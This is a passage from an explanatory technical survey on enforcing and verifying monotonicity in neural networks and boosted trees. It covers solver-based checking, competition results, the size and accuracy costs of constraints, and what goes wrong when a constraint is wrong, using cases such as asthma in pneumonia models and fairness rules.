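Sivaraman and colleagues' tool, COMET, also searches for violations with a solver. It describes each ReLU unit with two logical rules: the output equals the input if the input is positive, and is zero otherwise. Given these rules and the definition of a counterexample pair, the solver either finds a pair or shows that there is none.

They first used the solver to measure how often ordinary networks break monotonicity. These networks were small, with three layers of 12 or 16 units. For each test example, the solver looked for a variant that differed only in the monotone features and whose output was in the wrong order. The table shows how many test examples had one:

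| Dataset | Features that should be monotone | Test examples with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (Auto MPG) | Weight | 6.4% |
| Fuel economy (Auto MPG) | Weight, engine displacement and horsepower | 54.7% |
| Boston house prices | Number of rooms | 7.9% |
| Boston house prices | Crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure and cholesterol | 98.9% |

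On the Adult income data, the rate was 1.4% for one feature and 19.6% for another.

These rates include violations of any size, and the variant can be far from any real case. A patient counts as having a violation even if the predicted risk falls only slightly, at a cholesterol level that hardly anyone has. This probably explains why correcting the heart-disease predictions left accuracy at 85%, even though almost every patient had a violation.

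COMET can add the violations to the training data. For each training example, the solver finds the lower-ranked variant with the highest output and the higher-ranked variant with the lowest output, if they violate the order. Nobody knows the correct outputs for these invented cases, so Sivaraman and colleagues use a rule of thumb. If the model predicts a number, they give the example and its variants the average of their predictions. If it predicts a category, the variants get the example's own label, so a variant of a healthy patient counts as healthy however much higher its cholesterol is.

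Retraining on these cases removed an average of 62% of the violations on test examples. It also improved accuracy in several experiments. On Boston house prices, the squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66 when the constraint was on the crime rate. But most of the retrained networks still had violations. Choosing the retrained version with the fewest violations, instead of the one that fitted the training data best, made the corrected predictions less accurate.

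### Correcting each prediction

COMET's guarantee comes from the envelope introduced in the first section. Let D(x) be the set of inputs that are no higher than x on any monotone feature and equal to x on all the others. The upper envelope replaces the output at x with the network's highest output over D(x).

The proof that this is monotone for any network is short:

1. Suppose x′ is at least as high as x on every monotone feature and equal to it on the others.
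2. Every input in D(x) then also belongs to D(x′).
3. The highest output in D(x′) is therefore at least as high as the highest output in D(x).

The solver has to search all the monotone features together. Suppose there are two, and it instead searched along each separately and took the higher result. At (3, 5), it might find an output of 6 at (3, 3) by lowering the second feature. At (7, 5), it might find only 5 at (1, 5) and 4 at (7, 2), because reaching (3, 3) means lowering both features. The corrected output would then fall from 6 to 5 as the first feature rises from 3 to 7. A joint search from (7, 5) includes (3, 3) and prevents this.

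Correction hardly affected accuracy in the tests. With three monotone features, the squared error on fuel economy rose from 9.33 to 9.63, with a margin of error of about 3. In principle, though, the upper envelope can spread a mistake. If the network gives an absurdly high price to one implausible old car, every car that ranks above it gets at least that price. The lower envelope spreads absurdly low outputs in the same way. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better.

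Retraining and correction together reduced the fuel-economy error to 8.81, lower than that of min-max and deep lattice networks. The newer network by Sartor and colleagues, which has the constraint built in, again did better.

The larger drawback is time. Each corrected prediction took a few seconds, and larger networks took longer. This would be acceptable for one loan application but impossible for LHCb's trigger, which handles millions of collisions a second. Finding the worst counterexample pair anywhere in the box took 48 minutes for a single monotone feature, because that search covers every feature of two inputs, while a correction starts from a known input and varies only its monotone features.

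Some corrections don't need a solver. For example, if a person in the COMPAS data has three adult convictions, one juvenile felony and nothing else on their record, only 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of whole-number counts are at or below theirs. A program can run the network on all eight and take the highest output. This works for any model, including one that the user can only query.

### How far verification has scaled

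Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, and call neural network verification "an open problem".

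*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

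The leading tools rely much less on integer programming than Liu and colleagues did. They calculate upper and lower limits on the values in each layer from the limits for the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter limits for each. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once.

These tools can now handle some very large networks. The largest in the competition had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But each property concerned small changes to the pixels of one image, whereas monotonicity has to hold for every input in the box, which is a much larger region.

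Some problems in the competition covered a whole region, and their networks had few inputs. One set required safety conditions to hold in every state of a control system. Its networks had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 problems. Another set covered a full square of inputs, and several tools solved all 32 problems. Its networks had up to 67 million parameters, but they had only two inputs and many of their weights were zero. The number of inputs may therefore matter more than the number of parameters when checking a property like monotonicity.

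Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are still difficult to verify. The competition included two image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and the task was to determine whether tiny pixel changes could alter their answers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, taking about a second for each. That result may be unreliable, because ACT lost points elsewhere for ten incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, and the organisers of the transformer problems had removed most cases with known violations, so false proofs there could go undetected.

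Three sets of problems involved monotonicity:

- **Computer systems.** Some of these networks estimate how many database records match a query, and others choose the quality of a video stream. The properties included monotonicity and limits on prediction errors, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194.
- **Aircraft maintenance.** These networks predict how long a component will last. The monotonicity properties covered shifts of 5–20% from a given set of measurements, and seven tools solved every problem in the set.
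- **Collision avoidance.** These networks advise aircraft when to turn, and have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Four tools found a violation in all 50 problems, and no tool proved any of them.

The collision-avoidance result fits the finding by Sivaraman and colleagues that ordinary networks often break monotonicity. But Ladner and colleagues do not describe the property or how the organisers chose the 50 problems, so the result doesn't show how common violations are in such networks.

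Monotonicity has also become easier to state. Stating it means comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's format for properties could not express directly until a new version came out in 2026.

A proof can be wrong if the tool that produces it makes mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Such errors are hard to rule out partly because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that others can check it.

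### Which approach to use

The table compares the four approaches. Two rows involve dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some systems also use it during prediction to see how much the output varies.

| | Built into the model | Proof after training | Envelope | Sampled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | All | All in the stated box | All in the stated box | Only those tested |
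| After retraining | Still holds | Needs a new proof | Still holds | Needs new tests |
| Dropout during training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dropout during prediction | Holds with non-negative weights | Not covered | Holds if the same units are off throughout | Not covered |
| Main computing cost | Training, in most designs | Seconds to hours for each network | Seconds for each prediction | One run for each point |
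| Choice of architecture | Restricted | Any the solver can handle | Any the solver can handle | Any |
| Model trained by someone else | No | Yes, with access to the weights | Yes, usually with access to the weights | Yes |

Dropout during prediction can invalidate a proof of monotonicity because it changes the network. For example, 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) increases for x > 0, with a slope of 2 up to x = 0.5 and 1 after that. If dropout switches off the first unit, only −ReLU(x − 0.5) remains, which decreases once x passes 0.5. In a network with non-negative weights, switching off a unit is equivalent to setting its weights to zero, so the network stays monotone. Even then, the order of two predictions is guaranteed only if the same units are off in both, because a different random selection could reverse it.

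For a new model with a few inputs whose direction of effect is known, building monotonicity in is usually better than proving or correcting it after training. It needs no solver, the guarantee still holds after retraining, and accuracy no longer seems to be lower than with the other two approaches. It also makes some other properties easier to prove.

Proof and correction are more useful for a network that already exists and would be expensive to replace. If the network passes, a proof is better because it adds no time to predictions. If it fails, the solver's counterexample shows where the problem is, and an envelope can correct the outputs without retraining. Both methods usually require the network's weights. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs, as with many commercial language models, is limited to sampled tests, unless the monotone features take so few values that a program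 can try them all.

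## What does the guarantee cost in model size and accuracy?

Building monotonicity into a network rules out some shortcuts that an ordinary network can use, so the monotone network may need more layers or units for the same task. Mathematicians have proved how much larger it may need to be in the worst case. It may also predict less accurately, by an amount that depends on the data and on the model it is compared with.

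### Two layers are not enough

Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, studied networks whose units output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. No weight is negative, so every unit is monotone. A two-layer network of this kind outputs a weighted sum of its units' outputs.

Their smallest example has two features and three data points. The output must be 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). No two of these points are comparable, so the data are consistent with monotonicity.

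Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ is on at (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ reaches its threshold. If w₁ is at least as large as w₂, then 2w₁ also reaches the threshold, and the unit is on at (2, 0). Otherwise 2w₂ reaches it, and the unit is on at (0, 2). Every unit that adds to the output at (1, 1) therefore adds the same amount at (2, 0) or (0, 2). The outputs at those two points sum to at least 1, so they cannot both be 0.

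This argument assumes that the network adds no constant to its output. Allowing a constant breaks the example, though Mikulincer and Reichman write that one is straightforward to take into account. One unit that switches on when x ≥ 1 and another when y ≥ 1 give totals of 1, 1 and 2, and subtracting 1 fits all three points. Adding a fourth point, (0, 0) with output 0, restores the result. Any unit that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points and so acts as a constant. The remaining units must then fit the original three points without a constant.

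Adding a third layer solves the problem because units can then combine several conditions. The first layer tests whether x ≥ 1 and whether y ≥ 1, and a unit in the next layer switches on only if both are true. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers are enough for any continuous monotone function, but whether three always suffice is an open question.

### Why monotone networks can need more units

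The four-layer construction uses (d + 2)n units to fit n data points with d features. To approximate a function, it fits the function's values on a grid. Mikulincer and Reichman tested this on a function that gives a point's distance from the origin, using four grid values per feature. The network needed 64 units for two features and 32,768 for six. The largest error was about 30% of the function's range in both cases. Much of this growth in size comes from the grid, so an ordinary network built the same way would have it too.

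Monotone units can also require a larger network. To fit n points, each above the last in the order and each with a different output, the first layer needs at least n − 1 monotone units. This is because at least one unit must switch between each point and the next, and a monotone unit can switch only once, from off to on, as the input moves up the chain. An ordinary network can fit n well-separated points with a number of units that grows only like √n.

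Ordinary units can do more work because they can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a network has to round a number x between 0 and 8 down to a whole number. Three units are enough if each can see x and the earlier units:

1. A is 1 if x ≥ 4, and 0 otherwise.
2. B is 1 if x − 4A ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.
3. C is 1 if x − 4A − 2B ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Units A, B and C give the binary digits of the output, which is 4A + 2B + C. For x = 5.7, they give 1, 0 and 1, so the output is 5. As x rises from 0 to 8, C switches on four times and off three times, yet the output never falls. If every unit had to be monotone, the network would need seven of them, one for each step. With ten binary digits, that requirement would increase the number of units from ten to 1,023.

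### Circuits without NOT gates

With many features, the gap can be exponential however many layers the networks have. The proof relies on an older result about logic circuits, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 using AND, OR and NOT gates. Raising an input never lowers the output of an AND or OR gate, but it lowers the output of a NOT gate. Circuits without NOT gates can still compute every monotone function that isn't constant, but they may need far more gates.

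One example is the question of whether everyone in a group can be paired with someone they know. Introducing two more people to each other can't make a possible pairing impossible, so the answer is monotone in the list of acquaintances. Ordinary circuits can compute it with a number of gates that grows as a fixed power of the group's size. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that without NOT gates, the number needed grows faster than any fixed power. In 1988, Éva Tardos found another monotone function of a network of connections for which the gap is exponential.

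Mikulincer and Reichman carry Tardos's result over to neural networks in three steps:

1. They extend the function to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability that a connection exists. The output is the function's average value over the resulting random networks of connections. Raising a probability cannot lower this average, so the extended function is also monotone.
2. Suppose a small monotone neural network always came within less than ½ of the extended function. On inputs of 0 and 1, rounding its output would give Tardos's function exactly. A modest number of AND and OR gates can replace each unit, which would produce a small circuit without NOT gates. Tardos proved that no such circuit exists.
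3. An ordinary neural network can imitate a program that draws random connections, computes Tardos's function for each draw and averages the results. One fixed list of random numbers works for every input, so the network itself needs no randomness.

The ordinary network with d inputs needs a number of units that grows as a fixed power of d, while the monotone network needs at least e^(d^α) units for some positive α.

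This is a worst case, and a builder has little reason to expect it when modeling credit scores or car prices. Tardos designed the function to be hard, and the theorem requires accuracy at every input, not just on average. The theorem also covers only threshold units, and Mikulincer and Reichman leave the cases of sigmoids and average squared error open.

The theorem also applies only if every unit is monotone. The networks that Liu and colleagues proved monotone after training contain negative weights, so their intermediate steps can rise and fall as the binary digits do. Such a network might stay small where one with non-negative weights could not, but someone has to prove it is monotone.

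### How a correct constraint reduces error

A constraint can also make a model more accurate by stopping it from fitting some of the noise. Suppose two cars have the same true value, and each sale price differs from it by random noise with a variance of 1. Using each price as the estimate of that car's value gives an average squared error of 1. Half of this comes from error in the pair's average and half from the difference between the two prices. Isotonic regression removes the difference whenever the prices are in the wrong order, which happens half the time, so the average squared error falls to 0.75.

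The benefit shrinks when the true difference is large compared with the noise. If the true values differ by three standard deviations of the noise, the prices come out in the wrong order less than 2% of the time, so the constraint rarely changes anything. Averaging over more sales of each car has a similar effect because it reduces the noise. A correct constraint is most useful when data are scarce or noisy.

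If each car's value is estimated separately, with no constraint, the squared error of each estimate stays at 1 no matter how many cars are in the data. With isotonic regression on n cars ordered by one feature, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), and almost as fast as 1/n if the true values form only a few flat steps.

Monotonicity alone helps much less when there are many features, but Han and colleagues note that the n^(−2/3) rate holds again for any fixed number of features if their effects are additive.

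When the true values are monotone, isotonic regression's estimates are overall at least as close to them as the raw data are. But the practical gain is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because most models already smooth the data in other ways, such as by limiting tree depth.

### What constraints cost in credit data

Credit researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two borrowers who defaulted score 0.8 and 0.4, and two who repaid score 0.5 and 0.1, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

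*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. The training sets ranged from 700 to 829,347 cases. On the large datasets, the constraints usually reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. On smaller datasets with many constrained features, the loss was around 2–3%. The largest loss, 2.9%, would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87.

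This seems to contradict the statistical argument that constraints help most when data are scarce, but that argument assumes the constraints are correct. Koklev chose their directions from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and constraining more features makes an error more likely. The software can also exclude some monotone models, as LightGBM's default midpoint rule does. Comparing the models with and without constraints doesn't separate these causes.

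### Comparing monotone models with each other

Yew Lee Tan argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (October 2026) that this kind of comparison measures what lenders would give up for a guarantee they already have. Constrained boosted trees that use summaries such as a borrower's average or highest utilisation are already monotone in the monthly records. A lender considering replacing these trees with a monotone neural network would be choosing between two monotone models. Tan therefore requires both models to be monotone and measures what a lender gains by learning the summaries from data instead of choosing them by hand.

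Tan leaves out the trend summaries that break this guarantee, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy a lender would lose without them.

Tan's model processes a borrower's history one period at a time and keeps two numbers. The first is a running total. In each period, the model multiplies the old total by a decay factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new exposure, such as credit utilisation, after passing it through an increasing function. The second is the highest exposure so far, also passed through an increasing function. If the decay factor is 0.5 and the increasing functions leave exposures unchanged, exposures of 2, 4 and 1 give running totals of 2, 5 and 3.5, and a high of 4. A monotone network turns the two numbers into a score. Training sets the decay factor, the increasing functions and the final network together.

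Tan generated artificial histories of 24 periods and used 15 rules to set each borrower's chance of default. One rule depended on recent exposure, for example, and another on the longest run of periods above a threshold. Higher exposure never lowered the risk under any of the rules. Tan trained each model on 50,000 histories, tested it on 10,000 new ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. Because the true rule was known, Tan could calculate the best AUC that any model could reach.

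Tan also ran the usual comparison, against two ordinary networks that read the history in sequence. On five rules, the monotone model's AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0023 higher than that of the better ordinary network. The largest loss within any of the confidence intervals was 0.0017. The monotone model had 548 parameters, while the larger ordinary network had 12,961. However, Tan had built these five rules from running totals and highs, which suited the monotone model.

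### What the learned summaries missed

Tan trained the running total to reproduce each hand-made summary directly, to find out which ones the model could replace. The table shows the rank correlation on new histories, where 1 means the running total and the summary put the histories in the same order.

| Summary of the history | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Averages that give recent periods more weight | 1.000 |
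| Sum of all periods | 1.000 |
| Latest period | 0.999 |
| Number of periods above a threshold | 0.997 |
| Average of the last 3 periods | 0.967 |
| Average of the last 12 periods | 0.946 |
| Highest period | 0.934 |
| Longest run above a threshold | 0.924 |
| Lowest period | 0.829 |
| Weighted average of the first 8 periods | 0.628 |

The model's second number reproduces the highest period exactly, so that gap doesn't matter. The longest run is a more serious problem. Suppose a high period adds 1 to the running total, a low one adds 0, and the decay factor is 0.9. The history "high, high, low" gives 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, while "high, low, high" gives 0.81 + 1 = 1.81. The first history has the longer run, yet its total is lower. No decay factor can reverse this, because an earlier period never counts for more in the running total than a later one. The same limitation explains the poor result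 for the first eight periods.

The next table shows how much these gaps reduce AUC. All the models are monotone. The last column adds the missing summary while keeping the decay factor and the increasing functions fixed. For the longest run, it also adds the number of periods above the threshold.

| What determines default | Learned summaries | Trees with typical lender summaries | Trees with all 24 periods | Missing summary added |
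|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent exposure | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.838 | – |
| Highest exposure | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.747 | – |
| Longest run | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Early exposure | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
| Lowest exposure | 0.774 | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.783 |

In the last three rows, adding the missing summary brought the AUC to within about 0.001 of the best possible value. The choice of summaries therefore affected accuracy far more than the constraint did. Tan notes that lenders often treat a difference of 0.01 in AUC as important. The constraint lowered the AUC by much less than that on the rules that suited the model, while a missing summary lowered it by up to 0.072. Tan expects the longest run to matter in real consumer credit, because lenders define delinquency by consecutive missed payments, but artificial data cannot show how common any of these patterns are.

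Trees that used all 24 periods avoided the largest losses because they could split on any period, but they needed more data to do so well. On a rule that combined recent and highest exposure, they trailed the learned summaries by 0.004 with 50,000 training histories and by 0.018 with 1,000. With 1,000 histories, trees that used typical lender summaries roughly tied with the learned summaries. All these models had correct monotonicity constraints, so the advantage with little data came from having fewer inputs.

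Learning the decay factor helped only modestly. When the true factor was 0.1 and the hand-made summaries used only factors of 0.5 and above, the trees lost 0.019. But typical lender summaries include the latest period, which made up for almost all of that loss. Trees that combined both sets of summaries stayed within 0.004 of the learned model at every decay factor tested.

Tan also multiplied every exposure by eight to imitate extreme stress. The trees with typical lender summaries then gave 24% of borrowers the same maximum score, and their AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.790. The learned model reached 0.815, and monotone networks with hand-made summaries reached 0.848. The trees were still monotone, because a monotone function can have flat stretches, but they could no longer rank many of the riskiest borrowers against each other.

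### When the cost matters

For a model with a few well-understood features and plenty of data, the loss of accuracy from monotonicity is usually negligible. The exponential gap in size is a reason for caution if a monotone result depends on complicated combinations of many inputs, but it did not affect any of the credit models.

A larger loss, such as the 2–3% on Koklev's smaller datasets, is worth investigating before giving up the guarantee. A builder can remove the constraints one at a time to find the feature responsible. If the loss disappears only when one particular constraint is removed, the true relationship with that feature may not be monotone. The builder can also switch to a less strict enforcement method or add a monotone summary such as the longest run.

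## What happens when the assumed shape is wrong?

If a constraint makes a model less accurate, whether to drop it depends on why the builder imposed it. Some constraints express a belief about the world. Narayan and Zhao describe a coffee shop recommender that rated shops 30 kilometres away above shops 20 kilometres away, probably because of noise in sparse data. A builder who constrains the model to prevent this believes that people prefer nearer shops, and data could show that they don't. Other constraints express a rule about how to treat people, such as never marking applicants down for better grades, which data can't refute because the rule doesn't predict anything.

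### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would not have received the care that lowered it.

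The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they decided not to use the networks on patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every part. It also linked asthma to 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease to 18% lower odds and a history of chest pain to more than 30% lower odds, as Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*.

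A monotonicity constraint would only partly correct this. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 5% of patients with asthma who receive intensive care, but would kill 20% of patients with asthma who stay at home. If a tenth of the patients on record have asthma and all of them received intensive care, an unconstrained model predicts a risk of 5% for them and 10% for everyone else. If asthma may not lower the predicted risk, the best fit pools the two groups, as isotonic regression does, and predicts 9.5% for everyone. Asthma no longer looks protective, but the prediction is still less than half the risk for patients with asthma who stay at home. The constraint cannot recover the 20% because it sets only the direction of the effect, and the records contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could redraw the asthma term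 so that it raises the risk, but the experts would need information from outside the data to decide by how much.

The same thing happened with a real constrained model. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on 435 bladder-cancer patients to predict whether the cancer would return. It returned in 45% of patients with stage Ta tumours but only 28% of those with more advanced stage T1 tumours, perhaps because doctors treated the T1 patients more intensively. In the unconstrained model, raising a patient's stage by one level lowered the predicted risk in 74% of cases. Constraints on stage and six other features removed every such reversal, but stage then typically ranked 17th of 18 features in importance. Abbas and colleagues say the constraint "silences" the feature, which they consider safer than an inverted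 effect that could mislead doctors wherever treatment is different. But a doctor who expects the model to predict higher risk for advanced tumours will find that stage barely changes the prediction.

Whether a model needs correcting also depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care patients receive. The belief that asthma raises risk is about patients who get no special treatment. The records come from patients who did get it, so the belief can still be true even if it fits them poorly.

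The belief could still be wrong. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the intensive care explanation was the doctors' judgement of what had probably happened. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had about a 35% lower death rate over 28 days, while a flare-up of asthma was associated with higher mortality in intensive care. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found 22% lower odds of death among Spanish COVID-19 patients with asthma. Differences in treatment might explain these results too, but the results suggest that a single yes-or-no asthma feature may not always shift risk in the same direction.

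### When both extremes are dangerous

A monotonicity constraint can do more harm if the true relationship is U-shaped. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that risk was low at body temperatures of 36–40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. Blood potassium is another example. *Potassium levels and the risk of all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, which combines studies of patients with cardiovascular disease, reports that the risk of death in hospital was lowest at about 4.2 millimoles per litre and 65% higher at 5.0, the upper end of the normal range.

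Someone building a model with only fever in mind might require predicted risk never to fall as temperature rises. Suppose the death rate is 20% among 100 patients with unusually low temperatures, 5% among 900 with normal temperatures, and 20% among 100 with fever. The best fit under this constraint pools the first two groups and predicts 6.5% for both, less than a third of the cold patients' true risk. More data in the same proportions would not change this. Unlike the constraint in the asthma example, which brought the prediction closer to the truth, this one moves it further away.

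Sodium in the blood combines both problems. In intensive-care records from one hospital, Lengerich and colleagues found low mortality at 135–145 milliequivalents per litre and higher mortality on either side. But mortality fell again above 150, and patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145. An increasing constraint would hide the danger of low sodium, while a model without constraints would predict fairly low risk at very high sodium. The single-valley constraint available in lattice models would suit this case better, because it allows risk to rise on both sides but not to fall again above 150. As with asthma, though, the curve would probably go flat above that level.

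### Constraints as rules

Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological, after ethical theories that judge an action by whether it follows a duty rather than by its results. They consider two duties: not to penalise people for good attributes, and to favour the less fortunate. To test the constraints, they trained additive models with and without them on three public datasets.

In the law-school data, the ordinary neural network sometimes penalised higher test scores and higher grades. A student with a 2.5 grade average got a more favourable prediction with a test score of 10 than with 15. Boosted trees made similar errors.

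The credit data covered 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan. Only 122 of the training examples were people three or more months behind on their payments, and the unconstrained model fit the noise in their data. It predicted fewer defaults for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. The constraint prevented such predictions, which would have made some people look riskier for paying sooner.

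The third dataset came from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to fund school projects. Without constraints, a model with two features scored some projects at poorer schools below similar ones at richer schools. The constraints prevented scores from falling as a school's poverty or the number of pupils reached increased.

| Task | Features (monotone) | Measure on new examples | Unconstrained | Constrained |
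|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 (2) | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 (1) | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 (6) | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects | 28 (2) | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The law-school accuracies are a poor measure of the constraint's effect. About 94.9% of the students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would be about as accurate as either model. In TensorFlow's later tutorial on the same data, 125 students in one sample failed, and boosted trees predicted failure for only four of them. The constraint matters if a law school ranks applicants by the model's scores, but accuracy hardly reflects that ranking.

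The largest loss was on the credit data with 24 features, where the constrained model got about 70 more of some 6,000 test cases wrong. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They report only one random split of the data, which isn't enough to tell whether the loss was due to chance.

They also point out that a rule can reduce measured accuracy when the data are biased. If past recruiters marked down older applicants, a model that never penalises experience will predict those recruiters' scores less accurately. Such a loss is evidence that a constraint meant as a belief may be wrong, but it is an accepted consequence of following a rule.

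People can still disagree about which rule is right, and no dataset can settle that. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) requires that nobody could have got a better result by performing worse or by belonging to a different demographic group. If poverty counts as group membership, this conflicts with Wang and Gupta's duty to favour the less fortunate, because under that duty a richer applicant would have scored higher by being poor.

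### What a correct constraint leaves open

Even when the constraint is right, a correlated feature can carry the forbidden effect. Suppose past recruiters gave each applicant 80 points minus one for every year of experience. A company trains a model on these scores but forbids it to penalise experience, e. The data also include the number of years since graduation, g. Everyone in the data has worked continuously since graduating, so g always equals e. The following model then fits the old scores perfectly:

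score = 80 + e − 2g

It satisfies the constraint, because each year of experience adds a point when g is fixed. But among applicants who have worked ever since graduating, one who graduated 10 years ago scores 70 and one who graduated 30 years ago scores 50, the same scores the recruiters would have given.

To prevent this, the company has to remove g or constrain it as well. Abbas and colleagues excluded combined scores that included tumour stage, because the model could have used them to get around the constraint. Wang and Gupta warn that the method is fully effective only if the builder finds and constrains every relevant feature. They add that it doesn't directly apply to inputs without an order, such as addresses, photos or voice recordings.

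Experience and years since graduation rise together, like a car's age and mileage, so the guarantee doesn't apply when comparing an applicant with the same applicant a year later. It does ensure that an applicant who worked continuously won't score below an otherwise identical one who graduated in the same year and took a break. The bladder-cancer model's guarantee is similarly limited to comparing stages under the same recorded treatment, although doctors may well treat the more advanced tumour more intensively.

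A monotone model also doesn't necessarily treat groups equally. It can put group averages in the wrong order, as the first section showed, and Wang and Gupta prove that correcting a model to make it monotone can widen the gap between two groups. Suppose a funding model gives urban schools scores of 3, 1 and 0.5 at three rising levels of poverty, and gives every rural school 0. The closest scores that never fall as poverty rises are 1.5 for all the urban schools. If 90% of middle-level schools are urban but only 10% of the poorest are, the average score rises from 0.9 to 1.35 at the middle level and from 0.05 to 0.15 at the poorest. The poorest schools' average was 0.85 below the middle level's and is now 1.2 below.

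A model can produce equal results across groups and still treat individuals inconsistently. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts only men above a certain height and only women below it. If half of the men and half of the women were above that height, the team would accept half of each group, but at any given height it would accept only one sex.

In the school-funding experiment, the constraints reduced group differences. The largest shortfall in a poorer group's selection rate relative to a richer group's fell from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28 features.

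### How to detect a wrong constraint

The usual check is to retrain the model without the constraint and compare the two. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) did this in simulations, where the true curve was known. When that curve was slightly non-monotone, the constrained model had an error of 0.687, compared with 0.589 without the constraint. When the true curve was monotone and the models had almost no other protection against overfitting, the constraint reduced the error from 0.713 to 0.161.

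With real data, it also helps to check where the unconstrained curve goes against the assumed direction and how many cases lie there. Lengerich and colleagues automate the search for these places by finding points where the slope of each feature's curve changes sign. In the pneumonia data, predicted risk fell above age 100, but very few patients were that old, so Caruana and colleagues thought the fall was probably overfitting. A constraint is a sensible correction there, but a reversal supported by many cases needs another explanation.

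Similar accuracy does not show that a constraint is correct or unnecessary. The bladder-cancer models had AUCs of 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference well within chance, although one of them usually predicted lower risk for worse disease. Abbas and colleagues found the problem only by raising each patient's risk factors one at a time. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of 85,432 prostate-cancer patients, Vallon, Overman and colleagues also found that constraints based on a survey of clinicians changed how their model behaved without making it less accurate. The same training procedure can produce many models that are equally accurate but make different predictions for individual patients.

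A clear difference in accuracy can also mislead, as in the YouTube study, if the test cases come from the same source as the training data. On the pneumonia records, a model that treats asthma as protective would score better than one that doesn't, because the test patients with asthma, like those in the training data, received intensive care. Even a reversed constraint, which would prevent asthma from ever raising the predicted risk, would seem to improve the model.

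Evidence about treatment can help explain a reversal. Lengerich and colleagues found that patients received more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where mortality started to fall, which supports the explanation that treatment caused the fall. Abbas and colleagues could not test the same explanation directly because they had no measure of treatment intensity that was independent enough of cancer severity.

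## Does a monotone model resist people who try to fool it?

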